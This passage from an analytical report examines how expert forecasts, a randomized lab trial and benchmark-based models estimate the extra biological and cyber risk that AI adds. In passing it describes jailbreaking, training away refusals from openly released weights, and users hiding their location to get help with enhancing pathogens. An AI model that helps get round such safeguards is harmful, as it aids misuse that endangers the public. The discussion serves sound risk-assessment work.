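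Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full benchmark and uses only the 107 that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) also uses a text-only subset and finds that o3 performs about twice as well as expert virologists, so o3's advantage does not seem to depend on the images.

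### The answers

The table gives the median expert's answers for the scenarios that FRI put at the head of its summary.

| Assumption | Yearly probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

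Some of the other capabilities raised the forecasts about as much as the virology test did. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because the forecasts only count epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) own summary of the study, describes the superforecasters' results as "similar" to the experts'. Superforecasters and experts do not always agree. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, while the median biorisk expert gave 3%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The similar answers in 2025 make it less likely that the fivefold rise reflects only the worries of people who work on biosecurity.

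The experts disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. The 95% confidence intervals on FRI's chart measure how precisely the survey estimated the median, which can be precise even when respondents' answers are far apart. The later survey by Parry and colleagues gives a better indication of the spread. The middle half of answers to a nearly identical baseline question ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

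A fivefold rise in the median also does not mean that the typical respondent expected a fivefold rise. For example, if three respondents raised their estimates from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 2% to 3%, the median would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though none of them expected a fivefold increase and two expected the risk to grow by half or less. Measuring how strongly experts think AI affects the risk requires the ratio between each expert's two estimates.

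### The capability was already there

FRI also asked experts when models would reach each capability. Most expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected models to match the top team on the virology test after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and FRI found that o3 had already matched the top team. FRI thinks it likely that models had also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

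The respondents did not know that SecureBio was testing models on the benchmark while they answered. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist, co-wrote the study. Williams and colleagues carried out the comparison with teams later, because of what the survey had found, and Open Philanthropy's grant dates from March 2025. The panel was therefore forecasting when AI would match a top team's score before anyone had measured that score. A respondent who assumed that such a team would get 80% of the questions right would reasonably have expected a long wait, while one who knew that individual virologists averaged 22% might have given a much earlier date.

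Part of the error was about models that were already public. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75% and o1 better than 89%. Companies had released all four before the survey closed. These figures compare the models with individual virologists rather than a team, but forecasters who gave a date after 2030 still seem to have misjudged existing models as well as future ones. A related problem, according to the announcement of the test results, is that public models had overtaken experts many months before an evaluation could confirm it.

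The date was wrong by at least five years. One such miss would be compatible with good calibration, but models have probably met a second condition earlier than forecast too. Parry and colleagues also note that benchmark scores in general have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### An untested forecast of risk

The forecast of harm has not been tested yet, so it has not failed in the same way. It concerns 2028, and even that year will provide little evidence. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so one quiet year would barely favour the lower figure. It would take about 57 quiet years in a row to favour 0.3% by two to one, and about 190 to favour it by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour 1.5% by five to one, if people could agree on its cause.

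It may be hard to establish whether human bioengineering caused an epidemic. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* asks forecasters about a similar event before 2030. Because genetic and forensic evidence may not be conclusive, the organisers will rely on whether reputable sources find human bioengineering highly likely. They also exclude any finding about the origins of COVID-19, since that pandemic began before the question opened.

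How much the first error should reduce trust in the second forecast depends on its cause. The experts were mostly biologists and biosecurity researchers, who could misjudge the pace of AI and still understand what stops people from causing epidemics. But to arrive at the 1.5% forecast, they had to imagine how much a model that matched the top team could help an attacker. If they did not know how well current models did on the test, they may have imagined a model quite different from o3.

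### Cause or sign

Even if 1.5% is a good conditional forecast, it doesn't follow that the ability to pass the virology test adds 1.2 points of risk, because the futures in which the match occurs may differ from the rest in other ways. On a causal reading, 1.5% is what the risk would become if that ability changed and nothing else did, except as a result. On an evidential reading, the match is also a sign of what else is true of the world. Statisticians write the two quantities as P(epidemic | do(match)) and P(epidemic | match).

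An invented respondent shows how far apart they can be. In January 2025 she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI in general is about to improve very fast, bringing better biological design tools and more automated laboratories, and that the yearly risk in 2028 would then be 2%. If progress is slower, she puts the risk at 0.11%. Her baseline is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.11% = 0.3%.

She gives a match by early 2026 a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. If the match happens, Bayes' rule raises her probability of fast progress from 10% to 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.018) = 74%, and her forecast becomes

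0.74 × 2% + 0.26 × 0.11% = 1.5%.

She has reproduced both of the panel's medians while believing that virology troubleshooting has no effect on the risk at all.

Respondents probably had a mixture of both readings in mind. Donoughe told TIME that safety experts have long considered troubleshooting a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups, which is a causal claim. The panel's other answers may reflect some evidential reasoning. The median expert gave 1.5% if AI matched a team on a written test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza. The second result demonstrates danger far more directly, and on a purely causal reading it should carry at least as much risk. Respondents may have taken a top virology score as a sign that the AI would also help with other viruses and other steps. The difference could also be noise, since it is small and few people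 give consistent answers across thirteen hypothetical scenarios.

The panel's influenza forecast is also low compared with Righetti's model. If STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 50% in that model and every other input stays at its after-AI value, the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 3.5%, almost three times the panel's figure. Some of the gap arises because his model also counts smaller epidemics. The rest suggests that the panel expected stronger obstacles after the laboratory stage, or fewer people willing to try.

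The relevant figure depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to block virology questions needs the causal figure, because blocking them would not change the other features of a fast-moving world. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to hold in 2028 can use the evidential figure, because it needs to know how dangerous the world will be, whatever the cause.

### Whether 1.5% became the right estimate in April 2025

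TIME's article opened by suggesting that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. That would be true if models' troubleshooting ability itself causes the risk and they had lacked it the year before. The test result changed only what people knew, so if troubleshooting help does make epidemics more likely, the risk rose when companies released the models.

The case for adopting 1.5% is that someone who learns that a condition holds, and nothing else relevant, should move to the probability they had already given on that condition. The experts gave theirs before they knew the result, so they could not have adjusted it to make the result less alarming. The old baseline is also hard to keep, because it mostly covered the case where no early match occurred. A respondent who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given an early match must have put the chance of that match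 at 20% or less, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Her baseline was therefore mostly a forecast for a world without a match by early 2026, and she now knows the match has happened.

AI Frontiers makes a much stronger causal claim than the panel did. It compares a few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who use language models, and concludes that the probability of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude". This assumes too readily that people with access to a language model would be able to carry out a release. Righetti's model also has millions of potential attackers, but most of them fail in the laboratory or never try.

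The case against 1.5% is that people learned in April 2025 not only that the match had happened, but that it had come years before most of them expected. Either AI was more capable than they had thought, or the test was easier for a language model than they had thought. More capable AI would justify at least the full increase. An easier test would justify less, because a model might pass by drawing on wide reading and still be poor at helping a novice fix a failing experiment.

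FRI's question partly guarded against this. It placed the match in early 2026, more than four years before most respondents expected it, so a careful respondent would have asked what such an early match would show about the test. Probably few of the 68 did this thoroughly for one scenario among thirteen.

When the panel answered, there was little evidence on how much a high-scoring model helps an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in the month the survey began, concluded from this that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone, and that nobody had a detailed model or data showing how access to information raises risk along the whole path to an attack. The virology test weakens the first conclusion, at least for troubleshooting, because o3 scored about twice as high as virologists who had the internet. The second is a fair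 objection to the panel's 1.5% estimate, because the panel gave a number for the whole path without supplying the missing evidence.

More recent comments are mixed. In September 2026 Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, said that engineering pathogens with advanced AI still takes "quite technologically sophisticated actors", although he expects the barriers to fall (Pickover, *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*). *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are some evidence that people with something to conceal seek such help, but they do not show that any of the users wanted to start an epidemic. Someone may hide their location just to get around regional restrictions.

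Forecasters do not seem to have raised their forecasts to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues' survey, which FRI prepared after August 2025, again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. But that panel included different people, so we can't tell from its answer whether the original experts changed their minds. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again, which would show whether they updated as they had said they would, but not whether either number was accurate.

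An estimate between 0.3% and 1.5% is easier to defend than either figure. Someone who thinks the test is equally likely to be as meaningful as the panel assumed or to have almost no bearing on the risk would estimate 0.9%, the average of the two, which is still three times the 0.3% baseline. Returning to the baseline requires near certainty that the test is uninformative about the danger. Anyone who gave the original answers and now prefers 0.3% should be able to explain what they have since learned about the test.

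### Forecasts with safeguards in place

For its questions about safeguards, FRI used a different capability. It asked experts to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and to estimate how much certain measures would reduce the risk. In the 50% case, the full set of measures lowered the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. The baseline was 0.3%, so the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. In the 10% case, the full set also brought the forecast close to the baseline.

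The 0.4% is usually attributed to two measures. One is protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering questions that its developer trained it to refuse. The other is a legal requirement that companies making DNA and other nucleic acids to order screen both their customers and the sequences they request. FRI's fuller description includes another important condition, which is that frontier models must be proprietary, with developers keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to themselves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately and train away its refusals, so a single openly released model of similar ability could undo much of the benefit. The screening requirement would also have to apply in all major economies. When TIME reported the study, companies had no legal obligation to screen what they made.

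The reductions rest on the experts' judgement alone. FRI asked them to assume that the measures existed and to estimate the effect. It did not ask them to interpret trials of what share of dangerous orders screening stops, or of how long jailbreak protection holds against determined users. There are good reasons to expect a large effect. A novice who relies on AI for instructions and on a company for DNA faces two separate barriers, and if each independently stopped two-thirds of attempts, only one in nine would get through. But the barriers may not be independent, because people who can get around one may be unusually good at getting around the other.

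A forecast conditional on safeguards can also reflect both the effects of the safeguards and the conditions that tend to accompany them. If every major economy made screening compulsory, governments would probably also be spending more on detecting outbreaks and cooperating better on biosecurity. Some of the drop to 0.4% may reflect those differences, in which case a government that passed a screening law in isolation would get less protection than the figure suggests.

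Timing could reduce the benefit further. AI Frontiers estimates that a developer may need months to decide which questions a model should refuse, train it to do so, and add the filters to its products. The models that matched virologists on the virology test were already in public use when SecureBio published the result, so no developer had those months to prepare.

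## A randomized trial of novices in the laboratory and the forecasts made about it

Righetti and the 2025 panel both had to judge, with little direct evidence, how much AI models help novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that question so far. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. FRI then asked forecasters who had not seen the results to predict them and to estimate what they would mean for the risk of an epidemic.

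The new work is not independent of the earlier work. Righetti is one of the trial's authors, and Williams, first author of the 2025 survey, co-wrote FRI's account of the new survey. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board, although the authors say funders had no authority over the design.

### How the trial worked

The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Because the assignment was random, any other differences between the groups, such as in talent, are due to chance. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests,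 so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory and had to find out for themselves how to do five tasks. Three "core" tasks together represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not form a complete project. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

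Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

### What the result leaves open

With only nine successes in total, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

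The trial is better evidence against a large effect. A standard calculation from the raw counts puts AI's effect between about −10 and +7 percentage points, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's hypothetical trial. The two trials are only loosely comparable, because his would last three months and require a more complex virus.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI makes novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, and at the top it more than doubles their chances. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. This is weaker evidence than the main result would have been, because the researchers turned to the analysis after finding that few people completed the tasks,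 and because it generalises from only five tasks.

Other results also suggest a small benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

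An effect of this size would barely change Righetti's estimate. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.42 for everyone without a PhD, and nothing else changes, the yearly probability of an epidemic in his model rises from 0.15% to 0.17%, or to 0.21% at the top of the interval. The trial did not test PhDs, who account for most of his baseline.

### What the forecasters expected

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

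| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best but missed by the most, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. They mainly misjudged the novices rather than the effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, against 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. The virologists' ratio is the closest of the three to what Hong and colleagues later estimated, although a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

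I would not make much of the ranking: that is the natural caution with 17 virologists and one trial.

 None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between the groups was statistically significant at the usual level.

The forecasters also overestimated the models, whereas the 2025 panel had underestimated them. Someone who responded to the panel's error by assuming faster AI progress would have made a worse forecast for this trial.

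### Recording the update in advance

FRI also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A respondent who had expected almost no novices to succeed would have had reason to raise their forecast after learning that about one in seventeen did, most of them without AI. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for every change. For the same reason, the narrower range of answers in the second survey could reflect either better information or a wish not to stand out.

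The main advance in method was to ask respondents how possible future results would change their forecasts. They imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026, with the same design and newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

Asking people before a trial how each possible result would change their forecasts makes it harder for them to discount a result they dislike. Afterwards, they can usually find a reason to do so, such as that the tasks were too easy or the participants too skilled, but by then they have already stated how much a trial with those tasks and participants would count. Their answers also show whether the trial is worth running, since a result that could not change anyone's forecast would be of little use to a decision-maker.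 A developer could also use the answers to decide when to act. If it were unwilling to accept a risk above 0.5%, it could draw a straight line between the forecasts for 5% and 25% success, and prepare to act if about 15% of the AI group succeeded.

In Righetti's model, if laboratory success rises fivefold for everyone without a PhD and nothing else changes, the yearly probability doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%. The panel's forecast for a fivefold uplift rose by a similar factor, 2.3. In both cases the risk grows much less than novices' ability, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or people who are already skilled, or if obstacles outside the laboratory still hold novices back.

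The panel's answers are not fully consistent. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. Yet the panel put the risk at 0.7% if 25% succeeded in the imagined repeat. One reasonable explanation is that a jump from 5% to 25% in a year would also be a sign of rapid progress, with more to come before 2028. Another is that respondents did not consider their beliefs about novices when making their first risk forecast, and did so only when asked. If so, the conditional forecasts partly reflect how FRI asked the question.

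Respondents did not expect such a jump. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

### Strong on paper, weak at the bench

Participants could use models including o3, which had outscored most virologists on the written test. The models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that written questions barely test. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

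Another is that novices could not get the models' best performance. Specialists write benchmark questions in precise technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) cites a study in which novices using AI scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts. The model o3 scored 43.8% alone, though possibly not on the same questions. Novices therefore failed to draw out part of the model's ability before any laboratory work began.

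Novices gain a great deal from AI on other tasks, so poor use cannot be the whole explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Based on the contrast with Active Site's trial, the review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The gap between the two multipliers is wide, although they are not on the same scale, since one is based on correct answers and the other on completed laboratory tasks.

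The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one core task's planning step, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had tried a plan that could work, and 41% of those 29 completed the task.

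This matters for forecasts because a new model can give a beginner better advice, even though it can't improve their manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a defence. Both articles come from SecureBio, which helped develop the virology test, although RAND researchers worked on the first. The reanalysis is good evidence that advice was part of the problem, but it doesn't show how many people would have succeeded with better advice, since those who chose a workable plan may also have been more capable.

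The trial deserves more weight than the test in estimating what novices could do in mid-2025, because it measured people doing something close to the work in question. It was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simplified. But they also had only 156 hours and could not study at home, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

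### Trials with newer models

In an article for METR (2026), Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that setting it up took four people more than a year. He proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each model are still a good guide. The $1.9 million cost is between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. His proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

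A comparison of published studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory trials, both too small to detect a moderate effect. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In the other, which had ten, the AI group did somewhat better.

Evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from written exercises and benchmarks. Reflection, an AI developer, asked novices to write plans using either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so the comparison depended largely on who was in that group. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

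Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Such tasks could make benchmarks more like real laboratory work, but they still don't test novices.

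### Two panels, one baseline

The new panel's first forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, although by then o3 had met the condition under which the earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5%.

The new question defined the event more broadly, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, which should have raised the forecast, if anything. Differences between the respondents may explain more of the gap. The 0.3% and 1.5% in the earlier study are medians for experts alone, while superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the new panel. Some of the new respondents may also have been unaware of o3's result or thought it unimportant.

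Chance could also account for much of the fivefold gap between 0.3% and 1.5%. Opinions in the new panel varied so widely that its median is imprecise. If the earlier experts disagreed as widely, and opinions are roughly lognormal, the medians of two panels of these sizes could differ by a factor of about six by chance.

The panels agree much better about practical ability. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the new panel put it at 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat trial completed the core tasks. The second condition is easier to meet, because the trial used a simpler virus and supplied the materials, so the new panel may be somewhat more worried about a given level of skill. The forecast that attached a similar risk to a score on a written test now looks the weakest.

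A rough calculation shows how much the trial should lower the risk estimate. Suppose someone began with even odds that the virology test was as meaningful as the earlier panel assumed, and so put the risk at 0.9%. Suppose also that a meaningful test would imply that models triple novices' odds of success. The trial would then have had a 27% chance of finding no effect if the test was meaningful, and at least a 95% chance if models had no effect. Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the test is meaningful from 50% to about 22%, and the risk estimate to about 0.6%. If a meaningful test implied only a doubling of the odds, the trial would be weaker evidence and the estimate would fall to about 0.8%.

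## Cyber risk models built from benchmark scores and expert estimates

Cyber attacks happen every day, so an analyst estimating how much AI adds to cybercrime can use existing damage as a baseline. The biology estimates had to take their baselines from near misses and loose comparisons. Estimates of the damage from cyber attacks run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and police forces, insurers and security companies publish figures on parts of it.

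SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used this advantage to carry out the whole calculation, from a benchmark score to expected dollars lost per year. In March 2025 it published a pilot on a single step of one attack, and in December it published Murray and colleagues' four-factor methodology. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied that methodology to nine kinds of attack.

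### From scenario to baseline

SaferAI first chooses which scenarios to model. It combines types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible combinations in the methodology paper's example. It drops combinations that are unrealistic (such as hobbyists breaking into power grids), nearly identical to others or unlikely to change with AI, and favours attacks that have happened often. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the final list of nine scenarios.

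Each scenario then becomes a risk model with those four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage). The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. SaferAI divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 kinds of objective, and keeps a step only if failing it would end the attack.

One scenario involves a criminal group of about ten people who hold a small company's data to ransom. The model gives a group working without AI a 60% chance of getting into the company's systems, 50% of running its own code there, 70% of gaining wider access rights, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of locking the data. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of completing all five steps. A further step covers whether the victim pays.

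These baselines come from incident reports, industry surveys and police data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. Attackers seldom publicise their failures, and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations, so the records have large gaps and data on how often each step succeeds are rare. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such a review catches errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch obvious mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that they catch moderate ones. Murray and colleagues themselves worry that a reviewer who sees a finished model will stay close to its numbers.

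### From benchmark to question

SaferAI next looked for risk indicators. It considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used another AI model for grading. It also required benchmarks on which models did not already score near the maximum.

SaferAI chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It measures each exercise's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the rankings, and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

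Neither benchmark tests deception, although several of the scenarios depend on tricking an employee. Experts had to use a model's ability to find flaws in software to estimate how well it could write a convincing message or negotiate a ransom.

For each factor, SaferAI picks the more relevant benchmark and a few of its tasks, from easy to hard. It then asks experts, for each task, what the factor would be if criminals had unrestricted use of a model and that task were the hardest the model could solve more than nine times in ten. The answers do not go out of date with each new model, because an analyst can look up the model's score and read off the corresponding risk.

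### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the answers with the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate alone, discuss and then revise in private. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence. Experts do not have to agree, because the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically. For every quantity, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Their confidence is needed because people mean different things by "plausible". An expert who is 60% sure of a range of 10–40% is much less certain than one who is 95% sure of it.

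Collecting the expert estimates takes a lot of work. The small-company ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so an expert who answers every question gives 50 best guesses, each with a range, a confidence level and a reason, and then does a second round. SaferAI saved some effort by not asking about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

### The network and the sampling

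The last step combines these answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first. Each quantity has a rule that gives its probabilities for each value of the quantities pointing to it. In SaferAI's networks, the arrows lead from the two benchmark scores to the factors, and from there to the expected loss. Setting the scores to a particular model's results changes the factors and, through them, the expected loss.

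When an attacker has several ways to complete a step, the network needs a rule for combining their chances of success. Suppose two routes each have a 40% chance of success. If the attacker can try both and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is 40%. If both must succeed and they are independent, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

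The experts gave ranges, so SaferAI runs the network by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. One run (with invented numbers) might draw 230 groups, nine attempts each, a 7% chance of success and $400,000 of damage per success, for an expected loss of $58 million a year. The next run might use a more pessimistic expert and give $300 million. Together, the runs form a distribution. If a run mixed answers from different experts, extreme views would partly cancel out and the final range would be too narrow.

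The distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. For example, an attack with a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million a year. Experts might agree almost exactly on that figure, even though the loss in any given year would be either zero or $10 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately, and think their method probably underestimates the total where rare disasters account for much of the harm.

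### The pilot

The pilot covered one step in an attack on a large American corporation, in which a criminal group that has already tricked an employee tries to create and install working malicious software. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts a baseline estimate of 25% from professional forecasters. The experts then had 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest humans between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

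The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest of the tasks. The organisers had split the experts into two groups, and the second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. The table averages the final estimates each group gave for the first four tasks.

| Fastest human solution of the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
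|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| About 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| About 4 hours | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition exercises are self-contained puzzles, while real attacks involve many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

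Only five people answered for the harder tasks, three in Group A and two in Group B, and their final answers were close within each group. On the four-hour task, all three members of Group A gave between 55% and 60%, and both members of Group B gave 33%. Because the answers were so similar within the groups and so different between them, they look more like the results of two conversations than five independent opinions. One expert's answer for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The expert may have misread the question at first or given way to the others, and it isn't clear from the numbers which happened.

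Seeing the tasks in order from easiest to hardest may also have pushed up the experts' estimates, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Even so, the pilot showed that the experts disagreed about what the same benchmark results meant outside the benchmark. Murray and colleagues recognise that more exercises of the same kind would not have settled this, and they recommend uplift studies and other tests that are closer to the real activity.

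### The nine models

For the December study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in a discussion moderated by superforecasters. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the study used language models to simulate experts and produce the estimates.

Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI capability and report most results as multiples of the first, a baseline that assumes AI gives attackers no real help. The second level represents the best models of late 2025, and the third represents a model that can complete essentially every task in the two benchmarks. The table shows whether expected losses rise or fall with the late-2025 models.

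| Attacker | Attack | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Rise (largest of the nine) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Rise |
| One to three criminals | Theft of login details for resale | Rise |
| Criminal syndicate | Knocking a company's services offline | Rise |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, small company | Rise |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, large company | Fall |
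| State-backed group | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Rise |
| State-backed group | Sabotage of a large electricity supplier | Rise |
| Leading state's top unit | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

Losses rise further at the third level. In these results, AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor drives the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

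To find which factor matters most in a scenario, the modelers compare how much each one grows on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised their success rate by half and raised the damage by a third, expected losses would quadruple. The extra attackers would account for 50% of that increase, the success rate for 29% and the damage for 21%. This breakdown is useful to a defender with a limited budget because, if most of the increase comes from new attackers, hardening one step of the attack may do less good than making the whole crime less profitable.

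The human experts' discussion shows why the number of attackers is hard to estimate. Some argued that the main barrier to entering the ransomware business is credibility rather than technical skill. Established gangs want proof that a newcomer is serious, and one demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to pay a gang with a known name. Other experts expected AI to let newcomers work alone, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. The two benchmarks provide little evidence for either view.

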